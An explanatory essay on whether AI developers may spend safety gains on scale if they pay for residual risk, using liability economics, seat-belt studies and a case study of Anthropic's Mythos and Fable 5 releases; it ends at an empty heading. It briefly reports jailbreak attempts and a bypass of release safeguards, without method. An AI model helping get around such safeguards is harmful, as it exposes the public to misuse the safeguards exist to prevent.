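# Is It Harmless for AI Developers to Spend Safety Gains on Scale and Speed if They Pay for the Remaining Risk?

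## What offsetting is and why it matters who pays

Offsetting means responding to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Psychologists and economists usually call it risk compensation. Some call it the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in a 1975 study of car safety that drivers do it. The idea applies wherever danger keeps people from using something fully. When the danger falls, they have less reason to hold back.

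A driver keeps to 60 miles an hour on a country road because she fears a crash. She then buys a car with better seat belts and a stronger frame. Driving it at 70 is about as dangerous to her as driving the old one at 60, so she uses the improvement to drive faster and get home a few minutes earlier. That may be a sensible trade for her. But a cyclist on the same road now faces a faster car, gets no protection from its seat belts, and saves no time. Whether anything has gone wrong depends a good deal on whether the driver is held responsible for the danger to the cyclist.

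An AI developer can be in the driver's position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI safety can learn from disasters in other technologies, compares technical safety measures to seat belts in this way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent example. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers. It hoped to offer such a model to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. By then it had built new classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the timing was "very much due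 to" greater confidence in those guardrails (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after the restricted one.

Better safeguards came first, and a much wider release followed. The public may have ended up in more danger or less, depending on whether the wider release added more risk than the new safeguards removed. Offsetting also requires that the developer was holding back because of the danger. A developer that was going to release everything as fast as it could anyway has nothing left to speed up, so a safety improvement lowers the harm.

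### The terms

A developer can spend a safety improvement by training a more capable model, releasing it sooner or giving it to more people. For convenience, we can treat all three as one quantity, **scale**, written *x*. This is a simplification, since doubling the number of people who use a weak model creates quite different dangers from doubling a model's ability. But the basic argument assumes only that more scale brings more benefit, at least up to a point, and more exposure to harm.

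In an invented example, a developer sells an AI agent that pays household bills, and a million people use it. Scale here is the number of users. Each year, each user faces a 1 in 10,000 chance that a thief hijacks the agent and steals $1,000.

The **expected cost** of a harm is its size multiplied by its probability. For the bill-paying agent, that is $1,000 times 1/10,000, or 10 cents per user, and $100,000 a year for all users together. Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system with a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, so the expected cost is $2 billion. That figure is an average, and nobody would receive a bill for it, because the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't.

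A **safety gain** is a fall in the expected harm that each unit of scale causes. If the developer adds a filter that stops half of the hijackings, expected harm drops from 10 cents per user to 5, a safety gain of 5 cents per user. A better product is not always a safer one. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that people easily confuse the two, because a system that makes fewer errors also does less damage through errors. An agent that reads bills more accurately will send fewer payments to the wrong company, but it may be just as easy to hijack.

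**Residual risk** is the expected harm that remains after all the safety measures, here 5 cents per user, or $50,000 a year if the number of users stays the same. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the AI company's procedure for managing severe risks, includes assessing residual risk and then deciding whether to accept it. *Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the residual risk of "high-risk" AI systems be acceptable. Acceptability is a judgment about how much risk is left, which is a separate question from who bears it.

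Offsetting can use up some of a safety gain, all of it, or more than all of it. With the filter in place, the outcome depends on how far the developer expands:

| | Users | Expected harm per user | Total expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 1 million | 10 cents | $100,000 |
| Filter, no expansion | 1 million | 5 cents | $50,000 |
| Filter, some of the gain spent | 1.5 million | 5 cents | $75,000 |
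| Filter, all of the gain spent | 2 million | 5 cents | $100,000 |
| Filter, more than the gain spent | 3 million | 5 cents | $150,000 |

The table doesn't show who loses the money. **Paid harm** (*p*) is the part of the expected harm per unit of scale that the developer pays for. **Unpaid harm** (*u*) is the part that falls on other people. If the bill-paying company refunds some victims at an average cost of 2 cents per user, *p* is 2 cents. The other 3 cents are *u*, the losses of customers who never notice the theft or who give up on the claims process.

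The law routinely makes people pay for some of the harms they cause. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a passer-by hit by rubble from a nearby dynamite blast and a person who loses a hand to a neighbor's pet tiger. Both can expect compensation even if the blaster or the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions, because the law imposes strict liability (a duty to pay for the harm one causes, however careful one was) on abnormally dangerous activities. Pollution is the usual example of unpaid harm. Thomas Helbling's *What Are Externalities?* (2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, mentions harm to homeowners near a smokestack, higher health care costs and lost tourism. The factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for these harms. Economists call such a harm an external cost, or a negative externality.

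To **internalize** a cost is to bear it oneself, so that it counts in one's own decisions. If a court or statute made the bill-paying company refund every stolen dollar, the company would internalize the whole 5 cents per user and weigh it against revenue whenever it considered expanding. Refunds and damages are one way to make a company internalize a cost. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed another, a tax equal to the harm an activity does to others. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties can sometimes settle the matter by bargaining, as when a landlord pays a factory to cut its smoke because cleaner air will raise rents. But Helbling notes that bargaining needs well-defined property rights, low negotiating costs and no secrets between the parties. Millions of strangers who might one day suffer from an AI system can hardly negotiate with its developer, and they know much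 less about the risk than the developer does.

An outcome is **efficient** when total benefits minus total harms are as large as possible, whoever receives them. Suppose the bill-paying company is thinking of growing from 2 million users to 3 million, which would add $50,000 of expected harm a year. If the expansion brings $400,000 of benefits after running costs, it is more efficient to expand. But if the market is nearly full, and the expansion would earn the company $30,000 and benefit nobody else, it would destroy $20,000 of value a year. The company would expand anyway, because it pays only 2 cents per user, or $20,000 for the extra million, and keeps a profit of $10,000. If it had to pay the full $50,000, it would stay at 2 million.

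### The claim

Offsetting is contentious because full payment might make it acceptable. The claim to test is that **if the developer pays the full expected cost of the remaining risk, then spending safety gains on scale is efficient and needs no remedy**. As in the bill-paying example, a developer that pays for all the harm expands only as long as the benefit of further expansion exceeds the harm. When a safety gain makes each unit of scale less harmful, some expansion that was not worthwhile becomes so, and the developer goes ahead. On this view, offsetting turns a safety gain into useful products, much as the driver turned the safety of seat belts into an earlier arrival.

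Weil comes close to stating the claim when he argues that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only where the risks exceed the expected benefits. But his case for stricter liability starts from the premise that developers do not now bear the risks, some of them catastrophic, that they create by training and deploying the most advanced AI systems.

Offsetting differs from moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. A person who stops locking the door after buying theft insurance is an example of moral hazard, because the insurance reduces the owner's loss from a burglary without making one less likely. Offsetting is a response to a real fall in danger. A developer that has a better filter but doesn't pay for a large share of the harm has both reasons to expand, and the claim is a defense only of the expansion that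 the better filter justifies.

### Three things "harmless" could mean

Calling offsetting harmless might mean that **total harm is no higher than before**. By this standard, the bill-paying company can at most double its users after installing the filter. The standard is easy to apply, but it ignores benefits. If airplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes than do now, but few would prefer that world. A developer could also meet the standard by withdrawing a useful product.

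Or the speaker might mean that **the balance of benefit and harm is good**, which is the idea behind efficiency. Economists often express this with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay compensation. In practice, analysts add up what each person would pay to get the change or to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* objects that these sums depend on how much money people have, so it is unclear why a poor person's figure and a rich person's figure should measure well-being on the same scale. The objection matters for AI if the gains go mostly to wealthy customers and the losses mostly to people who can offer little to avoid them.

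The strictest meaning is that **nobody ends up worse off**. Economists call a change that meets this standard, and helps at least one person, a Pareto improvement. The customer who loses $1,000 to a thief and gets no refund is worse off, however many other customers benefit from the service. Full payment by the developer meets this standard only if the money reaches the victims and makes up for what they lost. Pigou's tax can give the developer the right incentive even if the revenue goes to the treasury and the victim gets nothing. When someone dies, no payment can compensate the person who died. The philosopher Larry Temkin challenges the standard itself. He argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, that equality can be good for a society without being good for any of its members, so a very unequal society might be worse than an equal one even if everybody in it were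 better off.

The claim is about the balance of benefit and harm, so it can be true even if total harm rises and particular people lose out. Someone who believes it is wrong for a company to endanger strangers without their consent, however large the benefits, can accept the economics and still object to offsetting.

### The order of the test

Testing the claim against a real developer takes six steps.

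1. **Set out the theory.** A model with numbers can show why a developer that pays the full cost would choose the efficient scale, and which assumptions that result needs.
2. **Find out whether offsetting happens.** If developers turn their safety gains entirely into lower risk, there is nothing to excuse. The difficulty is that nobody can observe what a developer would have released without the safety gain.
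3. **Ask whether paying is enough.** A developer might pay for every harm and still choose too much scale, for instance because it underestimates the risk when it makes the decision.
4. **Trace who pays for each kind of harm.** An injured person with a lawyer can often make a developer pay. That is much harder for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, or for small losses spread over millions of people, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to collect.
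5. **Add up the unpaid harm.** The size of the sum matters as well as whether it is above zero. An unpaid hundredth of a cent per user would change few decisions, while a small unpaid chance of catastrophe could be larger than all the refunds together.
6. **Choose a remedy that fits the gap.** Where someone can estimate the unpaid harm, a charge equal to it would restore the condition on which the claim depends. Where no charge could work, the alternative is a direct limit on scale.

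## Why paying the full cost makes offsetting efficient

A developer that pays for all the harm its systems cause weighs the same benefits and harms as an observer who counts everyone's gains and losses equally, so the scale that is best for the developer is also the efficient one. A safety gain changes both calculations in the same way, so this remains true after the developer expands. Pigou's tax and much of the economics of accident law rest on this reasoning. The figures below are hypothetical, but the result they illustrate is standard.

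### A developer that pays for everything

Suppose an AI product with a scale of *x* brings total benefits of 100*x* − 5*x*² after running costs, where *x* could be millions of users and the benefits millions of dollars a year. The people with the most to gain join first, so each further million users gain less than the million before. The total peaks at 500 when *x* is 10, because anyone who joins after that costs more to serve than the product is worth to them.

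Each unit of scale also causes paid harm *p* and unpaid harm *u*. For simplicity, let the developer collect all the benefits. It then ends up with

100*x* − 5*x*² − *px*

while the net benefit to everybody, the developer included, is

100*x* − 5*x*² − *px* − *ux*.

The developer can find its best scale by asking what a little more would bring. Economists call this the **marginal benefit**. Here it is 100 − 10*x*, the slope of the benefit curve. At a scale of 2, growth brings benefits at a rate of 80 per unit, and at a scale of 6 the rate has dropped to 40. As long as the rate is above *p*, the developer gains by growing. It stops where

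100 − 10*x* = *p*.

If *u* is zero, the developer's total equals everybody's total at every scale, so the same scale maximizes both. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell states the general rule that an activity is at its best level when its marginal benefit equals the cost of taking care plus the remaining expected harm.

With *u* at zero, three levels of danger give these results:

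| Paid harm per unit (*p*) | Scale chosen (*x*) | Benefit | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| 40 | 6 | 420 | 240 | 180 |
| 20 | 8 | 480 | 160 | 320 |

Suppose a new filter cuts *p* from 40 to 20, and the developer responds by growing from 6 units to 8. Total harm falls from 240 to 160, and net benefit rises from 180 to 320. If the developer had stayed at 6 units, harm would have fallen to 120, so growing gives up a third of the possible reduction. But the two extra units bring 60 in benefits and cause only 40 in harm, so everybody together is 20 better off than if the developer had not grown.

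When a product is more dangerous to begin with, offsetting can raise total harm above its level before the safety improvement. Cutting *p* from 80 to 40 makes the developer triple its scale, from 2 to 6, and total harm rises from 160 to 240. Net benefit also rises, from 20 to 180. The four extra units cause 160 in harm but bring 240 in benefits, and very few people could use the product before.

In this example, total harm peaks at 250 when *p* is 50. A safety gain that leaves *p* above 50 raises total harm, and one that starts from below 50 lowers it. A technology that starts out very dangerous may therefore cause more harm as it gets safer, until it is safe enough that further gains reduce harm. Before that point, the number of AI incidents would rise every year even if every developer paid in full and chose the best possible scale. Someone who judged the developers by that number alone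 would wrongly conclude that their safety work had failed.

None of this depends much on the shape of the benefit curve. A developer with a new filter can always keep its scale and speed unchanged and pay less for harm, so if it expands instead, it must expect to do even better. When it pays for all the harm and collects all the benefit, anything that makes it better off raises total benefit minus harm by the same amount. A safety gain then can't make matters worse, however much of it the developer uses to expand.

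### When some of the harm goes unpaid

Now suppose the developer doesn't pay for all the harm. Thieves sometimes hijack its AI agents to steal from customers, who get refunds, and sometimes to send fraudulent messages to strangers, who get no compensation. A new safeguard blocks suspicious payments but not the messages, so it cuts *p* from 40 to 20 and leaves *u* unchanged.

The developer increases its scale from 6 to 8 whatever the value of *u*, because *u* is not one of its costs. Net benefit was 180 − 6*u* before the safeguard and is 320 − 8*u* after it. The middle column below shows the result if the developer had kept its scale at 6, for instance because of a regulatory cap.

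| Unpaid harm per unit (*u*) | Before the safeguard | After, scale held at 6 | After, scale raised to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 300 | 320 |
| 10 | 120 | 240 | 240 |
| 30 | 0 | 120 | 80 |
| 70 | −240 | −120 | −240 |
| 90 | −360 | −240 | −400 |

**If *u* is below 10, the extra scale is still worth having.** The two extra units bring 60 in benefits but cause 40 in paid harm and 2*u* in unpaid harm to strangers, for a net gain of 20 − 2*u*. The developer does expand slightly too far. If *u* is 5, for example, the best scale is 7.5, but expanding to 8 is still better than staying at 6.

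**If *u* is between 10 and 70, the expansion does net harm, but the safeguard still helps overall.** With *u* at 30, the product did as much harm as good before the safeguard and has a net benefit of 80 after it. The net benefit would have been 120 if the developer hadn't expanded, so offsetting wasted a third of the improvement. A regulator who could hold the developer at its old scale would do better than one who let it grow, but banning the safeguard would be a mistake.

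**If *u* is above 70, the safety gain leaves society worse off.** When *u* is 90, society's loss rises from 360 to 400. The safeguard saves the developer money, which the developer spends on growth, and that growth does more damage to strangers than the safeguard prevents.

In this example, the safeguard does damage only if the product was already doing more harm than good, since any *u* above 30 made it a net loss beforehand. A safeguard can also backfire on a worthwhile product if marginal benefit doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose the first few million users gain much more, so that the product at a scale of 6 is worth 400 after paid harm instead of 180. Suppose also that customers are more responsive, so that the same cut in *p* takes the developer from 6 to 12. The safeguard is then worth 180 to the developer, with 120 from the lower bill on the first 6 units and an average of 10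 on each of the next 6. If *u* is 40, the product is still worthwhile, but its net benefit falls from 160 to 100. The threshold for a backfire is now a *u* of 30 instead of 70, because a stronger response in scale exposes strangers to more harm for each dollar the developer saves.

It also matters a great deal that the safeguard is assumed to do nothing for strangers. Many safety measures reduce paid and unpaid harm together. If a better filter stopped half of all hijackings, it would cut *p* from 40 to 20 and *u* from, say, 90 to 45. The developer would still expand from 6 to 8, but the net loss would shrink from 360 to 40. The worst results come from safety work aimed at the harms the developer pays for, which are the ones it has the most reason to work on.

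A safety gain that reduces only unpaid harm is never offset. Suppose that *p* stays at 40 while a new method of tracing fraudulent messages cuts *u* from 30 to 10. The developer stays at 6 because its own costs have not changed, so the whole improvement of 120 goes to the strangers. Unfortunately, its costs also give it no reason to make the improvement. It would pay up to 140 for the safeguard that halves its own bill, but nothing for the tracing method unless it had some other reason to care about the strangers, such as its reputation or conscience.

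Harm can also move from *p* to *u* without anything becoming safer. If the developer rewrites its terms of service so that customers lose half of their refunds, *p* drops from 40 to 20 and *u* rises from 0 to 20. This looks just like a safety gain to the developer, so it expands from 6 to 8, and net benefit falls from 180 to 160.

### How carefully, and how much

The two basic rules of accident law, negligence and strict liability, have different effects on scale. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) explains the difference by separating how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A driver chooses both how fast to take corners and how many miles to drive. Both choices affect how many pedestrians she is likely to hit, even if she is a good driver.

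Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, which gives her a strong reason to be careful. But she has no financial reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to take another trip, so she may go out "on a mere whim." Under strict liability she pays for the harm however careful she is, so she takes a trip only if it is worth more to her than the harm she can expect to pay for. Shavell's proof is the same as the one given above for the AI developer. The strictly liable driver's own total is the same expression as the total for everyone, while the careful driver's total under negligence leaves out the expected harm.

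A numerical example in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) shows the effect of each rule. People can do something risky, such as walking a dog that might bite, once or several times. The total pleasure of doing it one, two, three or four times is 40, 60, 69 and 71. Moderate care costs 3 each time and leaves an expected loss of 10 to others. With no care at all, the expected loss is 15. These figures lead to the following choices:

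| Rule | Times | Pleasure | Cost of care | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| Negligence | 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| No liability | 4 | 71 | 0 | 60 | 11 |

A negligence rule recovers most of what is lost without liability, because it makes people careful. The remaining loss is small here, but it grows with the danger that care can't remove. Shavell thinks it is unimportant for mowing a lawn and serious for blasting.

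For businesses, paying the full cost works through prices. In Shavell's 1980 article, competing taxi companies charge fares that just cover their costs. If careful companies owe nothing for accidents, the fares leave out the harm to pedestrians, and people take too many taxis. Strict liability raises the fares by the expected harm, and demand falls to the right level. The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that an AI developer collects all the benefits itself, because its customers can collect them as long as the price they pay includes the harm.

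Under a perfect negligence rule, the AI developer from the earlier example takes all reasonable care and owes nothing for the residual harm of 40 per unit. It therefore expands to a scale of 10, beyond which more users would bring no benefit. Net benefit is 100, compared with 180 under strict liability. A new safeguard, which the developer adopts because the courts would otherwise find it negligent, then cuts the residual harm to 20 per unit. The developer is already as large as it wants to be, so it doesn't expand, and total harm falls from 400 to 200. Net benefit rises to 300, but the strictly liable developer reached 320 even though it did offset. The absence of offsetting may only mean that the developer never had to pay for the harm from expanding.

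In practice, negligence rules are less clear-cut, because courts make mistakes about how careful someone was and employees have lapses that their employers can't prevent. As Shavell points out, a business that is sometimes liable despite its efforts will take some account of how much harm its activity does. A developer under a negligence rule therefore usually has a *p* between zero and the full residual harm.

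Courts don't usually treat an excessive amount of an activity as careless, because they would have to decide how much is right, and Shavell doubts that they could. A court can tell whether a driver was speeding, but it can hardly work out how many miles she ought to drive in a year. It would be at least as hard to decide how many users an AI model should have, or whether its release should have waited six months. There are exceptions. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, gives the example of a narrow, icy mountain road, where even careful driving may be negligent unless the trip is very useful. A court could reason in the same way about releasing a model that no known safeguard makes reasonably safe.

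The same problem arises with anything else that courts leave out of their standard of reasonable care, such as Shavell's example of research into safety technology. If courts don't consider how much of this research a company does, a company under a negligence rule will do too little. Negligence can therefore lead to both too much scale and too few safety gains. Shavell notes that adding a tax on the amount of the activity would correct the excess scale. In the developer's case, the tax would be 40 per unit, falling to 20 after the safeguard.

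American courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell objects to the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which he found in no other country. Driving is common, so drivers escape strict liability for hitting pedestrians, although the number of trips makes the total harm very large. Even a single company's gas pipelines can count as common if they run through the whole community. The requirement doesn't apply to injuries from defective products, but it could matter for harm that AI systems do to strangers. The more widely people used such a system, the stronger the developer's argument that the activity was too common for strict liability. The developer could then expand further without paying for the added harm,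 unless it was negligent.

The label "strict" can be misleading when applied to product liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on how the law should deal with AI, describes how American product liability has drifted toward negligence. Someone who claims that a design was dangerous usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. If there was no safer way to build the model, the developer may owe nothing for the remaining harm, at any scale.

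### Matching the payment to the harm

The developer will choose the right scale only if a little more scale adds as much to its expected bill as to the expected harm. Matching the total bill to the total harm isn't enough. Suppose harm grows faster than the number of users, because a popular AI agent attracts more thieves, and totals 15*x*² at scale *x*. If a regulator charges a flat 60 per unit, the developer grows to 4 and pays 240, exactly the harm it causes. But at that scale, a little more growth adds harm at a rate of 120 per unit and benefit at a rate of 60. The best scale is 2.5, where the net benefit is 125 instead of 80. A fixed annual payment of 240 would be worse, since the developer would have no reason to stop before 10.

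The payment also has to equal the *expected* harm, but nobody needs to know in advance which accidents will happen. Shavell describes an injurer who, without precautions, has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident. The loss is 100 in 80 percent of accidents and 500 in the other 20 percent, so the expected harm is 18. If courts make the injurer pay the actual loss, the expected payment is also 18. If they cap damages at 100, the expected payment drops to 10, which leaves 8 of the expected harm unpaid, and the injurer will refuse to spend 15 on a precaution that would prevent 18 in harm.

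A similar gap opens when some victims never sue, perhaps because they can't tell who injured them. In theory, courts can close it by multiplying damages. If half of the victims sue, awarding them twice their losses makes the developer's expected payment equal the total harm. But the right multiplier depends on the chance of a lawsuit, which courts may have little idea of.

Charging too much is also wasteful. If the true harm is 40 per unit, a developer charged 60 stops at 4 units and one charged 20 goes on to 8. Net benefit is 160 in both cases, compared with 180 at the right scale. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) warn of both mistakes. But small errors do little damage, because the loss grows with the square of the error. Undercharging by 20 reduces net benefit by 20, while undercharging by 10 reduces it by only 5. So the claim that full payment makes offsetting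 efficient still roughly holds if a developer pays 95 percent of the harm. It is doubtful if the developer pays half, or if the unpaid part is much larger than anyone has estimated.

A company can pay for the risk it creates through lower prices, as well as through a court or a tax office. Shavell explains that if diners know how likely each restaurant is to give them food poisoning, they will pay less for a risky meal, so the restaurant will bear the cost of the risk. A customer who understands what an AI agent might do to her bank account can likewise pay its developer less. This works only as well as customers understand the danger, and if they underestimate it, they buy too much. People who buy nothing from the developer cannot make it pay for risk in this way.

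Full compensation can also lead victims to make worse decisions. Pedestrians who know that drivers will pay for every injury have less reason to avoid busy roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can give both drivers and pedestrians the right incentives, because each side would have to bear all the losses to drive or walk the right amount. One solution is for drivers to pay the state while victims bear their own losses. For AI, this would give customers a reason to think before handing an agent all their passwords, but it would also leave many of them with losses they could not have prevented.

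Market power complicates things in the other direction. A company with few competitors limits its output to keep prices high. If it also pays for all the harm it causes, customers buy less than the efficient amount, as Shavell notes. With a *p* of 40, the efficient developer would choose a scale of 6, but a monopolist that charged all its customers the same price would stop at 3. If each unit caused an unpaid harm of 30, 3 would be the right scale, and the monopolist's limit on sales would happen to cancel the effect of the unpaid harm. This would be a poor policy to rely on, especially where several developers compete to release their models first.

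The proofs also make large assumptions about people and institutions. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists them: everyone is rational, self-interested and perfectly informed, nobody has insurance, there are no other market failures, and the courts work as the law intends. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, then describes the distortions that appear when these conditions fail, including companies too poor to pay for the harm they might do, overconfident founders and the prospect of a government bailout. If a company is bailed out or can't pay, harm goes unpaid and the thresholds above apply. But overconfidence can lead a developer to expand too far even if it later pays for everything. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have worked on liability for AI systems with highly uncertain side effects, and Philip Trammell has modeled the case in which the harm is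 human extinction.

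## How to tell whether safety gains are being spent

When a developer releases a stronger model soon after improving a safeguard, it may be offsetting, or it may have been about to release the model anyway. To tell which, an observer has to know what else was changing at the time and whether the developer had been holding anything back.

### Signs and other explanations

The plainest sign is a release that depends on a safeguard. The developer says it will keep a model from the public until some protection works, and releases the model when it does. A developer might also test for less time than it used to, raise the level of danger at which its own rules demand extra protection, or open to everyone a model that it had offered only to vetted customers. Each of these changes can have other causes:

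| Change | What else could cause it | What would point to offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Release follows a safeguard | The developer built the safeguard to meet a release date it had already set | Equally strong models stayed unreleased while the safeguard was missing |
| Shorter testing | Pressure from rivals, or automated tests that do the same work faster | Testers check less than before, and the developer says better safeguards make this acceptable |
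| Higher danger threshold | Pressure from rivals, or a threshold that was badly drawn | The change follows a particular safety advance |
| Wider access | Cheaper computing or new data centers | Access widens only for the version that has the safeguard |

Competition is especially hard to rule out because it can combine with offsetting. A developer that fears being overtaken wants to release sooner, and a safeguard gives it an acceptable way to do so.

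Time lags also hide the effect. A filter can go live in a day, but a bigger model takes months to train. The hypothetical developer that grew from 6 units to 8 after installing its filter would cause a total harm of 120 at first and 160 later, so anyone who measured early would conclude that it had kept the whole gain as safety. Measuring later makes it hard to tell how much of the growth the filter caused, because AI companies grow quickly for many reasons. A developer can also expand before the safeguard arrives. If it expects a safeguard to be ready in summer, it may start training a larger model in winter, and a comparison of the months before and after the safeguard would then show no jump.

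### Ordinary drivers and racing drivers

Economists have looked hardest for offsetting in car safety. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government began in the 1960s to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without such devices. Sam Peltzman tested this in 1975 by estimating, from the years before the rules, how the death rate depended on factors such as income, speed and drinking. He then projected the rate forward, compared it with the actual rate, and found no reduction in deaths.

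In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman concluded that drivers had probably begun to take more risks. His national figures also suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars and more were dying outside them. Robertson (1977) disputed this second claim in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*. If Peltzman was right, drivers spent their safety gain partly by putting pedestrians in more danger.

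Later studies mostly found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham also used figures over time and found some offsetting, but the direct effect of the devices was much larger (*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, 1984). Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting (*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, 1985). In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states that had introduced seat-belt laws at different times, which helps to separate the effect of belts from national trends. They found that greater belt use reduced traffic deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more carelessly.

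In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls the study behind his estimate "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He still thinks any regulation leads to some offsetting and that the dispute is about how much.

Racing drivers seem to respond more strongly. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average, because drivers became more reckless. In NASCAR, the American stock car league, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) found that drivers also took more risks as their cars became safer, though not enough to cancel the whole benefit. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010) found that after NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory in 2001,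 serious injuries to drivers became very rare, but accidents increased.

Part of the disagreement over whether drivers offset safety gains by taking more risk comes from the data. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found offsetting but relied on totals for whole countries or states. Such totals mix people who have a safety device with people who don't, and they also reflect many other changes from year to year. When Winston and his colleagues looked at individual drivers instead, they still found evidence of offsetting. Airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers used the protection to travel faster.

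The drivers also differ. Speed limits, traffic and habit hold a commuter back, perhaps more than the fear of dying does, and she may hardly think about her seat belt. Fear of injury is one of the few things that slow a racing driver, who wins prizes for going faster and knows exactly what protection he has.

An AI developer is more like the racing driver, because it competes to be first, tests its safeguards closely, and decides on each release deliberately. The racing studies are therefore probably the better guide to whether developers respond to safety gains at all. They are a poor guide to how much developers respond, because a developer, unlike a racing driver, mostly puts other people at risk.

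### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic documented its releases of Claude Mythos Preview in unusual detail. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company let its staff use an early version widely on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. On April 7 it gave the model to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of that program, Anthropic planned to try the safeguards needed for a general release on a less dangerous model first.

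On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

A week is a short time for such a change. Anthropic may have finished testing in those days, or it may have lowered its standard. A less dramatic possibility is that it gave up precision to release sooner. The June 2 post described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards were strong but not precise. They caught most requests about biology and chemistry, dangerous or not, and some harmless requests about computer security. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release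 the model safely as soon as it could.

The best evidence of offsetting comes from two versions of the same model that Anthropic released on the same day. It released Fable 5, which had the full safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos 5, which had some of them removed, only to vetted partners. Competition, cheaper computing and a wish for revenue affected both versions, so they can't easily explain why one was released much more widely. Without the safeguards, Anthropic apparently would not have released a model of this class to the public in June.

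Anthropic might still have made a general release later without the safeguards. It expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might have released theirs without safeguards. Nolan reported that Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. And it charged 60 percent less for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview, so cheaper computing may partly explain how many people could use it. The safeguards may only have brought a general release forward by a few months.

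The seat-belt case also differs because the government imposed seat belts on drivers, who then responded, while Anthropic built its safeguards in order to release the model. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic had ruled out a general release regardless of the safeguards, it would have had much less reason to build them. It is therefore misleading to compare what happened with a world in which Anthropic had the same safeguards but kept the model restricted.

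Total risk from misuse probably rose on June 9. Before then, a criminal could hardly use a Mythos-class model without stealing it or getting help from inside a partner organization. Afterwards, anyone could try to jailbreak one, or get around its safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. On June 12 the US government restricted foreigners' access after learning that Amazon researchers had found one way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users.

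Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. In the company's tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so this bypass may have added little danger. The months of restricted access also helped, because partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and criminals can't exploit the ones they fixed. The release could be worthwhile even if it raised the risk of misuse, as was the case for the hypothetical developer whose product was very dangerous to begin with.

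A plan for what to release if the safeguards failed, written before Anthropic tested them, would be firmer evidence. Error rates published before and after each update would also help. A classifier can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and greater accuracy lets the developer reduce either mistake. If Anthropic used the whole improvement to block fewer harmless requests, the danger would stay the same and users would get more from the model. That would be complete offsetting, and anyone could calculate it from the published rates. Anthropic has said it wants to block fewer harmless requests over time. The July classifier instead flagged more of them. In October, Anthropic began offering qualifying security professionals three levels of access with less blocking.

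### Changes to safety frameworks

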